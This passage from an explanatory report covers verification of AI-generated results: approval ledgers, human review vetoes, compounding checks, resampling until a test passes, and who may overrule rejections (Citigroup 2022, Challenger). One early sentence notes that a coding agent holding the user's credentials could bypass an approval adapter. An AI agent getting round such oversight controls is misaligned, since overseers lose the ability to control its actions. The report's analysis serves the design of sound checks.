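| The approval policy and ledger state in force when the transaction began | An approval under old rules authorises an action under new ones |
| The path that the workflow took | An approval on one branch covers an action on another |

If any check fails, the adapter blocks the action. This works only if the agent can't access the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that common coding assistants usually run commands where they can access the user's own credentials, so an agent could bypass the adapter.

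The system may reuse an earlier approval only if the policy version is the same, the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid and sufficient, and the new case matches the old one exactly after the system removes differences that don't matter. For code, the repository, change and test output must all be the same. The system then writes a new ledger entry that points to the original decision, and it can't base one reused approval on another. If any condition isn't met, the case goes to a person.

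The policy can also allow rules that skip review, such as for documentation-only changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 recorded decisions to see how many reviews such rules and exact reuse would have avoided, and how often the recorded human decision differed.

| Recorded decisions | Number | Reviews avoided by exact reuse | Reviews avoided with rules added | Disagreement among all avoided reviews |
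|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by AI agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Machine translations for Wikipedia | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | about 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% | about 38% |

For code, exact reuse is safe but saves almost no work. For writing suggestions, even an identical context doesn't guarantee the same decision, because one writer may accept a phrase that another rejects. The worst result came from a rule that skipped review for short, supposedly low-risk translations. The human translator had decided differently in about 63% of the cases this rule added. The team could trace the problem to that rule because the ledger records which rule produced each decision.

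A disagreement isn't always an error, since translators also edit acceptable drafts. The records contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the replay couldn't test that condition with real data. In a separate test on 999 artificial workflow plans, the design accepted every sound plan and rejected every plan with a missing or misplaced approval. Nobody has yet compared it with an approval system in daily use.

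A careless approval can meet every condition in the design. Meeting those conditions shows that someone with the right authority approved this version under these rules. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the decision was correct.

### Conditions for a real veto

A human reviewer stops a wrong result only if four things happen in turn:

P(stopped) = P(examined) × P(fault recognised) × P(refused) × P(refusal holds)

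Each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed 68% of changes, so human review could have stopped at most 68% of faults if faults were spread evenly. If reviewers recognised half the faults they looked at, refused the change in four of five such cases, and every refusal held, they would have stopped about 27% of all faults. If any of the probabilities is zero, human review stops no faults.

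The chance that a reviewer examines a result properly depends on how much time they have for it. Someone who has to clear 300 results in six hours has 72 seconds for each. If a proper review takes ten minutes, they can do 36, and somebody has to decide what happens to the other 264. The honest options are to hold those back or label them as unreviewed.

Reviewers need information and competence to recognise a fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, describes a hiring system that transcribes recorded interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. An overseer who sees only the rating can't tell a poor answer from a badly transcribed one, so they need the recording as well. They also need the skill to judge interviews without the system, and feedback on how their decisions turned out. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained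 that they lacked this feedback, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

A reviewer has the power to refuse a result if their rejection keeps it out of use until someone with the authority to overrule them does so openly. A reviewer without that power can only advise, and may still take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. The law has its own tests of whether a person's involvement is meaningful.

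Rejecting a result must not make more work for the reviewer than approving it. Suppose a reviewer spends an hour arguing over every rejection. If they approve a wrong result, they spend ten hours on repairs, but only if someone traces it back to them, which happens one time in five. Approving a wrong result therefore takes them two hours on average, so a reviewer who wants to minimise their own work will reject only results that they think are more likely wrong than right. But if the company loses 100 hours when a wrong result is approved and one hour when any result is rejected, rejection saves the company time on average whenever the chance that the result is wrong exceeds 1%.

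Penalties like this are easy to create by accident. When a company counts merged pull requests as success, every refusal lowers the count, although He and colleagues didn't test whether this influenced reviewers. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, even the discriminatory one. In interviews, professionals also said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

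### The case for keeping human reviewers

A check can be worth having even if it misses most faults. If 100 wrong results pass every automated check and people stop 27 of them, that may justify a lot of reviewing when each fault could injure someone or empty a bank account. This benefit has to be weighed against the reviewers' false rejections and the delay, as with any other imperfect check.

There is also evidence that people do more than click "approve". Among similar pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more comments from reviewers and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. The share of changes with a written human comment fell by almost half, but total volume tripled, so the number of changes with a comment rose by about two-thirds.

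Translators notice problems that automated checks miss. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for patterns in 25,004 cases where a translator had disagreed with a decision to skip review. They found that the translator had smoothed awkward phrasing in 1,768 cases and moved phrases around in 1,531, while 145 cases involved specialist terms. The automated checks had covered the glossary, length and structure, and missed all of these. The search explained only 14% of the disagreements, and nobody checked its labels by hand, but avoiding awkward phrasing is a plausible example of an unwritten rule.

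A correction can also prevent later errors. If translators keep replacing the same wrong term, the team can add it to the glossary check, which will then catch it automatically. Without human review, the team loses this source of new checks and its best chance of finding faults of a kind nobody had thought to test for.

Green argues that human oversight can do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. An agency that would have rejected an unreliable algorithm may accept it once somebody promises that a person will check every decision. Green therefore wants the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. A company could gather the same kind of evidence with little effort by adding results with known faults to the review queue and counting how many its reviewers stop.

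## How many wrong results get through a series of checks?

A company can measure how many wrong results one check stops by planting known faults in its review queue. But most pipelines run several checks in a row, and their users need to know how many of the results that pass every check are wrong. That depends on how often the checks miss wrong results, how often they reject correct ones, and how many results were wrong to begin with.

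Let w be the share of results that are wrong before any check. Let m be the share of wrong results that pass every check, and k the share of correct results that do. Then

share of accepted results that are wrong = (w × m) / (w × m + (1 − w) × k)

The top of the fraction counts the wrong results that get through, and the bottom counts everything that gets through.

### Three checks in a row

A hypothetical pipeline produces 1,000 results, 200 of them wrong. Three checks catch 80%, 70% and 50% of the wrong results that reach them, and falsely reject 5%, 5% and 2% of the correct ones. If the checks are independent, the share of wrong results that pass all three, m, is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, and the share of correct results that pass all three, k, is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.88.

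| | Correct results left | Wrong results left, independent checks | Share wrong | Wrong results left, shared blind spots | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 800 | 200 | 20% | 200 | 20% |
| After check 1 | 760 | 40 | 5.0% | 40 | 5.0% |
| After check 2 | 722 | 12 | 1.6% | 36 | 4.7% |
| After check 3 | 708 | 6 | 0.8% | 29 | 3.9% |

In the last two columns, checks 2 and 3 tend to miss whatever check 1 missed, so they catch only 10% and 20% of the wrong results that reach them. Nearly five times as many wrong results get through.

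Testing each check alone won't show how much the errors they catch overlap. Suppose check 1 catches 80% of errors, and check 2 catches 85% of those but only 10% of the ones check 1 misses. Check 2 then catches 70% of all errors, so on a fresh sample it has the same catch rate as an independent check that catches 70% of errors.

When the generator gets worse, a larger share of the results that pass the same checks are wrong. If 800 of the 1,000 results are wrong, the three independent checks accept 24 wrong results and 177 correct ones, so 12% of accepted results are wrong, 14 times the earlier rate.

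### Trying again until something passes

Many pipelines have the generator try again after a rejection. Suppose 1% of its attempts at a problem are correct, and a test passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of producing a correct answer that passes and a 9.9% chance (0.99 × 0.10) of producing a wrong answer that passes. About 91% of passing answers are therefore wrong (9.9 / 10.9).

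| Attempts allowed | Nothing passes | A wrong answer is accepted | A correct answer is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 31.5% | 62.2% | 6.3% |
| 40 | 1.0% | 89.9% | 9.1% |

More attempts make it more likely that an answer passes the test, but don't make a passing answer more likely to be right. With 40 attempts, the pipeline almost always returns a passing answer, and someone who sees only that answer can't tell whether 39 others failed.

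Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a general formula for the chance that the pipeline ends up with a correct answer:

S_N = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

N is the number of attempts, a is the chance that one attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that one attempt is accepted. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the success rate levels off at a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. In the example, a is 0.01 and s is 0.109, so no number of attempts can raise the success rate above 9.2%.

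That ceiling would rise if the test passed fewer wrong answers or if the generator improved. The test would have to pass only about one in a thousand wrong answers for 91% of accepted answers to be right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that, for tests that pass every correct answer, the share of wrong answers among those that pass always rises as the generator's accuracy falls. Even with the three independent checks from the previous example, 77% of accepted answers would be wrong if only 1% of attempts were correct.

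### What Stroebl and colleagues found

Repeated attempts might let a cheap, weak model match a strong one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave one model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software faults. The share it solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system solved 43%. These figures count a fault as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests. The mathematics problems had no such tests. A different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced at least one correct answer in 10,000 attempts for 98.4% of them, but majority voting or a scoring model selected a correct answer for only about 41%.

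Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, studied what happens when the tests are imperfect. Later work builds on this paper, whose mathematical model extends an earlier one by Davis and colleagues. The experiments used two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had written much more thorough tests. The original tests served as the pipeline's check, and the thorough ones showed whether a solution was correct. Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 solutions per exercise from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

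Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For several of these models, a passing solution was less likely to be correct than a single attempt by GPT-4o. Such a model can't match GPT-4o's accuracy by retrying, even with unlimited computing power.

To account for the harm from wrong solutions, the team also gave each accepted correct solution a benefit of 1 and each accepted wrong one a penalty between 0 and 8, then looked for the limit on attempts that gave the best average outcome. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison. At high enough penalties, the best limit was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all.

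This decline occurs because a real pipeline handles easy and hard problems together. The table above describes a single problem, so the share of wrong answers is the same for the first pass and the fortieth. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model of this mix to Llama 3.1 8B. It treats 58% of exercises as easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and the rest as hard, with 13% correct. The tests stop 75% of wrong solutions. Under this model, a solution that passes on the first attempt is wrong 16% of the time. An exercise that needs a second attempt is probably hard, so a solution that passes on that attempt is wrong 42% of the time. On the third attempt, the figure is 58%.

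The number of attempts before a pass is therefore useful evidence about whether to trust the pass. Pipelines can easily log this number, and a reviewer who sees only the solution that passed needs it.

The study has important limits. Its exercises are short, its models date from 2024 or earlier, and people wrote its tests, whereas many pipelines now have a model write them. The gap between weak and strong models came largely from exercises with poor tests. The number of attempts worth making varied by model, because the share of wrong solutions rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, a difference Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain.

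### What later work adds

Iyengar found that, across 17 models on HumanEval, wrong solutions from stronger models were more likely to pass the original tests. The rate ran from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but he measures the share of wrong solutions that pass, while they measure the share of passing solutions that are wrong. This difference is why his results seem to contradict those above.

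A stronger model's accepted solutions can be wrong less often even if the tests miss more of its mistakes. Suppose a weak model is right 5% of the time and 2% of its wrong solutions pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong solutions pass. About 28% of the weak model's accepted solutions are wrong, compared with only 3% of the strong model's. Because the tests catch a smaller share of the strong model's mistakes, a team that upgrades its generator can't reuse the catch rates it measured with the old one.

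Shared blind spots among AI judges also limit what retrying can achieve. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems had each been accepted by at least six of eight language models. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and overall success barely changed. On graduate-level science questions, however, the extra verdicts helped by up to 4.8 percentage points. A majority vote generally strengthens whatever most judges already believe, so it makes results worse when most of them believe a wrong answer.

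No fixed number of attempts or verdicts suits every task, so Iyengar recommends a pilot in which a team runs a few dozen attempts on tasks with known answers and fits the formula to the results. On tasks outside the pilot, the best versions of this method came within 0.7 percentage points of the best possible choice, while every fixed rule he tried fell short by at least 2.5 points in at least one case. He used only existing public data, much of it from models from 2024 or earlier.

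*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) simulated faulty checks in a system that works through many problems on a limited budget and retries each one until an answer passes. At intermediate budgets, letting some wrong answers pass increased the number of problems the system solved correctly, because it used fewer attempts on hard ones. A cap on attempts would also save those attempts, without accepting wrong answers.

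All of this counts a result as correct if its final output is right. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions with correct final answers and found flawed reasoning in some of them for every model and method they tried. Drawing more samples didn't fix this. Checking against an answer key can't catch these solutions, which matters if somebody plans to reuse the reasoning as well as the answer.

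### When a result is good enough to accept

The comparison that settles whether a broken check should fail open or closed also gives a threshold for accepting a single result. Let B be the benefit of using a correct result, L the loss from using a wrong one, and q the chance that the result is right. If withholding a result brings neither, using it is worth q × B − (1 − q) × L on average, which is positive when

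q > L / (B + L)

If a wrong result does as much harm as a right one does good, L/B is 1 and the result only has to be more likely right than wrong to be worth accepting. If L/B is 8, the probability that the result is right must be above 88.9%, and if L/B is 99, it must be above 99%.

In the invented pipeline with three independent checks, 99.2% of accepted results are right, which is enough to justify accepting them even when L is 99 times B. If the checks share blind spots, the figure is 96.1%, which is enough when L is 8 times B but not when it is 99 times B. The threshold also explains why Stroebl and colleagues recommend few attempts. In their figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a result that passes is right 84% of the time on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If L equals B, the second attempt is worth making but the third isn't. If L is 8 times B, even the first isn't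 worth making.

A pipeline can also escalate uncertain cases. A machine that reads printed characters, for example, can either guess at an unclear character or reject it for separate handling. Chow (1957) treated this choice as a statistical decision problem, with weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's 1970 rule for a choice between two labels, with a penalty of 1 for an error and c for a rejection. The machine picks a label if that label's probability is above 1 − c, and otherwise rejects the case. If c is 0.2, the probability must be above 80%.

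The same reasoning works for a pipeline. Let C be the cost of escalating a result to a stronger check, and assume this check is always right. Escalation is worth q × B − C, because the pipeline uses the result if it is correct and discards it if not. Escalating is better than accepting the result outright when q is below 1 − C/L, and better than discarding it when q is above C/B. In the next table, C is a fifth of B.

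| L/B | Accept above, if escalation is impossible | Discard below | Escalate between | Accept above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 20% and 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 20% | 20% and 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 99 | 99% | 20% | 20% and 99.8% | 99.8% |

The top row matches Chow's rule with c = 0.2. In the bottom row, results that pass three independent checks no longer qualify for acceptance. They are right 99.2% of the time, but the expected loss from the other 0.8% is about four times the loss from escalating. When escalating carries little loss, a pipeline should therefore accept fewer results without another look and escalate doubtful results that it would otherwise throw away.

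A stronger check is less useful if it makes mistakes, so the range in which to escalate shrinks. Uncertainty about q is a bigger difficulty, because nobody knows it exactly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. But the decision depends only on which side of a threshold q falls on, so at a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether q is 88% or 96%.

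*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, distinguishes two reasons for declining. A case may be ambiguous, because the available information fits more than one answer, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. The model's own confidence can help find ambiguous cases, but the model may be confidently wrong about novel ones, so a separate filter that compares each case with the training data is more useful for those.

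### Five levels of commitment

Few teams can quantify L for every result. As a practical substitute, Architecture 2.0 offers five ordered commitment levels, based on how hard a step is to undo, how far a mistake could spread and who would bear the consequences.

| Level | Examples | What the evidence must include | Role of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Generating ideas, settings or questions to study | Basic validity checks and a record of where the result came from | Broad use is acceptable |
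| Experimental | Running simulations, choosing candidates for closer study | Versions and settings, a baseline, rejected candidates, a statement of uncertainty | Automated, with review |
| Implementation | Changing a circuit description, tests or software interfaces | Tool checks, regression tests, evidence that the parts work together | Limited, with gates that can reject |
| Integration | Changing an interface between subsystems, or a policy that affects the product | Checks across several tools, compatibility and security checks, explicit escalation | Advisory, or subject to human approval |
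| Irreversible | Final manufacturing choices, releases to a whole fleet or to customers | An independent record of evidence, a check that can reject, an audit trail | An accountable person decides |

Moving up the ladder raises L, which raises the required q. At the bottom, L is often tiny. If testing an idea takes an hour and a good idea saves a hundred hours, the idea is worth testing even if it has only a 2% chance of working. A team that demanded 99% certainty at this stage would test almost nothing. But a 2% chance of working would be far too low to justify ordering a chip.

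These levels set the thresholds for the commitment rule, which requires a result to have enough evidence for the proposed step. For example, a proposed circuit change with no independent check drops back to the experimental level until it gets one. Architecture 2.0 also asks teams to write down in advance what will force an escalation, such as an estimate outside the calibrated range, a failed tool check, a security boundary or a decision that affects another team's product.

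The ladder has no numbers, so a team can't use it to decide whether 96% or 99% is enough for an integration step. Architecture 2.0 also acknowledges that organisations will order the steps differently. Still, a rough level that everyone agrees on before seeing the result is probably more useful than a precise threshold that somebody adjusts afterwards.

### Why cheap checks usually come first

If every check can veto a result and gives the same verdict regardless of its position in the sequence, the order of the checks doesn't affect which results pass. It does affect the amount of work, because later checks run only on results that earlier ones passed.

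Suppose the three independent checks from the invented pipeline take 1, 10 and 60 minutes per result. Checking the 1,000 results takes 884 hours in that order and 1,160 in the reverse order. The saving is modest because most of the results are correct and have to go through every check in either order. If 800 of the 1,000 are wrong, running the fastest checks first takes 304 hours and the reverse order takes 1,104. Putting the fastest checks first therefore saves the most time when a generator produces many bad candidates.

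Price alone doesn't settle the order, however. If check A costs c_A and rejects a share r_A of what it sees, and check B costs c_B and rejects r_B, then running A first costs c_A + (1 − r_A) × c_B per result. Running B first costs c_B + (1 − r_B) × c_A. Comparing the two shows that A should go first when

c_A / r_A < c_B / r_B

Checks should run in order of how much time they take per rejection, starting with the lowest. A one-minute check that rejects 1% of results takes 100 minutes per rejection, while a ten-minute check that rejects half of them takes 20, so the slower check should go first. Architecture 2.0 similarly argues that an hour of expert review that exposes a basic security flaw may be worth more than 100 hours of computer time spent on a slightly better performance estimate.

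The formula counts every rejection as useful, which is a mistake if many of the rejected results are correct. A crude first check can discard correct results before a better check runs. It should be able to veto a result only for faults it detects reliably.

### What false rejections cost

Small rates of false rejection add up. If each of ten checks independently rejects 5% of the correct results that reach it, about 40% of all correct results are rejected. In the invented pipeline, the three checks reject 92 of the 800 correct results.

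Additional checks help least when they tend to miss the same errors as earlier ones. Checks 2 and 3 together reject 52 correct results, whether or not they are independent of check 1. If they are independent, they also stop 34 wrong results, which makes them worthwhile when a wrong result does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If they tend to miss the same errors as check 1, they stop only 11, and the pipeline would do better with check 1 alone unless the harm is more than about 4.7 times the benefit.

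False rejections matter even when the generator can try again, because every extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. If the test in the 40-attempt example rejected half of the correct answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would rise from 91% to 95%. Stroebl and colleagues say that false rejections are less of a problem than false acceptances because the generator can try again.

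Retrying also fails if the check rejects the same kind of correct answer every time. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a widely used scoring program for school mathematics that looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number. It marks a correct solution wrong if the model phrases its conclusion differently, so a model that habitually writes "So the total is 42" could fail on every attempt.

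With only one attempt, a false rejection is final. Iyengar examined an AI reviewer that judged repairs to real software and withheld any it rated less than 50% likely to be right. With a single attempt per fault, the filter cut the share of faults repaired from 32.5% to 25.1%, so it threw away nearly a quarter of the good repairs. His method turned the filter off for one attempt, used a lenient setting for two, and a stricter one for four or more. These settings depend on his scoring, which counts a wrong repair and a withheld one as equally bad. If a wrong repair could take down a payment system, losing that many good ones might be acceptable.

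## Who may overrule a rejection and accept the risk?

Most organisations let someone overrule their checks, because otherwise a false rejection would be final. Overruling lets good results through, but also bad ones that a check had caught. Whether it does more good than harm depends largely on who can overrule a check and who bears the consequences.

### Five roles

Five roles lie between a proposal and the harm it might do.

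| Role | What it involves | Who might fill it in a software release |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Putting a result forward for use | A coding agent or an engineer |
| Rejecting | Stopping the result | A test suite that blocks the release |
| Overruling | Setting the rejection aside | An engineering director |
| Accepting the residual risk | Agreeing to bear the chance of harm that remains | The head of the service |
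| Answering for harm | Explaining it, repairing it, paying for it or taking the punishment | The company, and sometimes named people |

Software can propose results and reject them. A program could also overrule another program's rejections, but the two would then act as a single, more lenient check. A person or an organisation must accept the risk and answer for any harm, because a program can't pay compensation or be fired.

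Overruling a rejection and accepting a risk often happen in the same meeting, but either can happen without the other. If a test failed only because the test server was down, a director can overrule the failure without adding risk to the release. A result that passed every check still carries some risk, which somebody has to accept even though there is no rejection to overrule.

Job descriptions often blur the roles. Architecture 2.0 lists "rejection and commitment" in a single row of its table of responsibilities and assigns both to the architect. This is clearer than leaving them unassigned, but it lets one person set a limit, waive it and approve the result. FedScoop's opinion article *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* makes a related complaint that a reviewer at a US agency can satisfy the requirement for human involvement while somebody else, or nobody, has the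 power to suspend the system and the duty to take responsibility for it.

### When one person holds several roles

Someone who can overrule the rejection of their own proposal usually receives a larger share of the benefit from a success than of the loss from a failure. Suppose the loss from a wrong result (L) is 100 times the benefit of a right one (B). Under the acceptance rule from the previous section, L / (B + L), the organisation should then require a 99% chance that the result is right. If the proposer receives a tenth of the benefit, through a bonus, but bears only a hundredth of the loss, their loss is ten times their benefit, and their own threshold falls to about 91%. They could honestly believe that a result is 95% likely to be right and release it against their employer's interests.

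Giving the checker every power creates the opposite problem, because a safety officer who takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for good releases has no reason to approve anything.

When the same person rejects a result and overrules the rejection, the rejection may go unrecorded. An engineer who sees a failed test, decides it doesn't matter and reruns the pipeline with the test switched off has overruled a check, but the record shows only a pass. People who aren't exposed to a risk may also accept too much of it, as a manager in an office might when other people operate the machine.

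Separating the roles takes time and staff, so it isn't always worthwhile. A researcher testing an idea on their own computer can fill all five roles without endangering anyone. Separation becomes more worthwhile the more harm a wrong result could do.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer set out to sell $58 million of European shares. Two British regulators later fined the firm, and each published a detailed account in a *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of large financial firms.

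The order form had one field for the value of the basket of shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion across 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader checked the size, but the figure they looked at depended on an outside price feed that wasn't working. The software used −1 as the price instead, so the screen showed −58,000,000, which looked exactly like a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the true value.

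The order system then opened a window with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of them visible without scrolling. By the PRA's count, 65 were hard blocks, which no individual trader could override, and the rest were soft blocks. The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft blocks. Without scrolling down, the trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click.

One soft block compared the basket's total value with a $100 million limit. This warning was the most likely to expose the mistake, because the order was more than 4,000 times the limit. But because of the missing market data, the message didn't include the total, only a note that the value could not be found.

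| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Sent on after the trader's confirmation | 291 | $196bn |
| Refused by the trading system (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after they had begun to execute | 242 | $163bn |
| Neither blocked nor suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

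Before the third step, a final window showed the correct total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Little of the order reached the market, mainly because the trading program was designed to spread its sales over the day. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup's broker-dealer lost $48 million on the incident. After a 30% discount for settling, the FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million.

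The hard blocks stopped only 56% of the order by value because they applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, so smaller pieces of the basket went through. The soft blocks stopped none of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of the whole basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. That limit was 69 times what the London trader meant to sell and less than 1% of what they entered, so it would have stopped the mistake and allowed the intended trade. London got the same block eleven days after the incident.

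The trader proposed the order, overruled the warnings by clicking "OK", and exposed Citigroup to $196 billion of sales. Citigroup had separated these roles better for orders already in the market, where a different team had the power to release suspended orders. That team was on leave that morning, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate any of the 284 alerts about large orders. Another monitoring team, whose system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had noticed an odd position on another screen and cancelled the order.

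The PRA considered the failures more serious because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018, as had the firm's own risk and compliance staff. The desk continued trading despite this criticism.

### Why people dismiss soft blocks

Suppose a check examines 10,000 orders, 100 of which are wrong. It flags 95 of the wrong orders and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 correct ones. A trader who dismisses every warning is right 84% of the time (495 out of 590), and each false warning makes the next one easier to dismiss.

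Being right 84% of the time is enough only if a wrong order does less than about 5.2 times as much harm as a correct order does good. If a wrong order could do 100 times as much harm, dismissing every warning would do far more harm than good overall, even though it would nearly always seem sensible to the person doing it.

The notices don't record how often traders at Citigroup dismissed warnings on ordinary days, so habit may not explain this case. The FCA put more weight on the design of the window, which let a trader override hundreds of warnings without reading them. A better soft block would show the largest discrepancy first and have the trader retype the total, but the person who made the mistake would still decide whether to proceed.

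Even a hard block can go wrong if the person who responds to it lacks relevant information. In May 2018 a client asked the same firm to help move 3,516,027 shares from another bank. The firm was to buy and sell that number at the day's closing price, so that the two orders cancelled out. The exchange refused both because each exceeded its €20 million limit per order. A desk that handled refusals saw the refused purchase, split the order in two and resubmitted both parts. The first, for two million shares, went through just before the closing auction ended. Nobody noticed the refused sale until afterwards, and the unmatched purchase pushed the price up. When the price fell back the next morning, the firm lost $2.7 million.

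The desk had obeyed the exchange's limit, but it didn't know that the purchase was one of two paired orders, because the trader hadn't mentioned it and the monitoring software didn't link them. Someone who overrules a rejection needs to know at least as much about the result as the person who proposed it.

### A rejection reversed under pressure

On the evening of 27 January 1986, after a long conference call with NASA, managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, deliberately overruled their engineers' advice not to launch Challenger the next morning. The engineers feared that cold would stop the rubber seals in the boosters from closing properly, and recommended waiting until it was at least 53 °F (12 °C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center attacked the recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked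 for a break, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the US president, concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer, at Marshall's urging and against the views of its own engineers. The NASA officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the objection.

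Formally, nobody overruled the rejection that evening. It had been withdrawn, so no senior official had to waive it or accept a risk that the engineers considered too high. When a procedure requires a signature to overrule an objection but not to withdraw one, people have an incentive to press the objector to withdraw it. Organisations can close this gap by treating any objection withdrawn after a challenge as overruled, and by sending the original reasons to senior officials with the decision.

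### Systems that name who accepts the risk

The US military decides in advance how senior an official must be to accept a given risk. Its safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. A hazard that could kill someone is a high risk if its likelihood is occasional, serious if remote, and medium if improbable. The current edition, the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), leaves the choice of officials to separate defence instructions. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) assigns them as follows.

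| Risk | Who accepts it | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The head of acquisition for the service or for the whole department | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
| Medium or low | The manager of the programme | No |

The engineers have to document that the risk has been accepted before they expose people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. This principle stays the same when job titles change. For example, the Air Force began calling its programme executive officers portfolio acquisition executives on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), a notice to its acquisition staff.

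The users' representative speaks for the people who will operate and maintain the equipment. According to a briefing published by NDIA (2015), an American defence-industry association, requiring the representative's agreement lets users block acceptance of a risk they find intolerable, because they, rather than the officials who buy the equipment, will face the danger. The veto covers only hazards of the equipment itself. In the field, a commander can accept operational risks without asking the officials who bought it.

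The scheme's weak point is the hazard rating, because the lead engineer who assesses each hazard works for the programme manager. The manager can accept the risk alone if the engineer rates the hazard as medium, even if it could kill someone, but has to persuade a more senior official and the users if the engineer rates it as serious. So the scheme depends on somebody outside the programme being able to challenge the rating.

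US federal computer systems have a similar named decision-maker, the authorizing official. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the role in SP 800-37, last revised in 2018. A system's owner puts it forward, and assessors test its security and privacy controls and report their findings. The authorizing official, a senior official or executive, then either refuses or authorises the system to operate, which means explicitly accepting the remaining risk. Staff can prepare the decision, but the official can't delegate the acceptance of risk. The authorisation can carry conditions and an end date.

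Under this arrangement the assessors have no veto. They can report that a control has failed, but the official may still authorise the system, in their own name and after receiving the report. Authorizing officials often run the operation that the system serves, so they understand what a refusal would disrupt but also share the proposer's interest in approval. NIST's process has no equivalent of the users' veto.

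US bank regulators rely instead on the quality of the objection. Banks use statistical models to set loan terms, estimate losses and detect fraud, and a 2011 supervisory letter, SR 11-7, set out how they should control the risk of error. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies as SR 26-2, replaced that letter on 17 April 2026. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis of a model by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

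Effective challenge differs from comment because the critic must have standing. It still isn't rejection authority, because an influential critic can lose the argument. Under the guidance, banks should define responsibilities and watch for conflicts of interest between model developers and testers, but they decide for themselves who may overrule a critic.

The guidance is also unenforceable, and it is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing, so a bank that lets an AI agent propose decisions has to design its own controls.

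### What a sound waiver records

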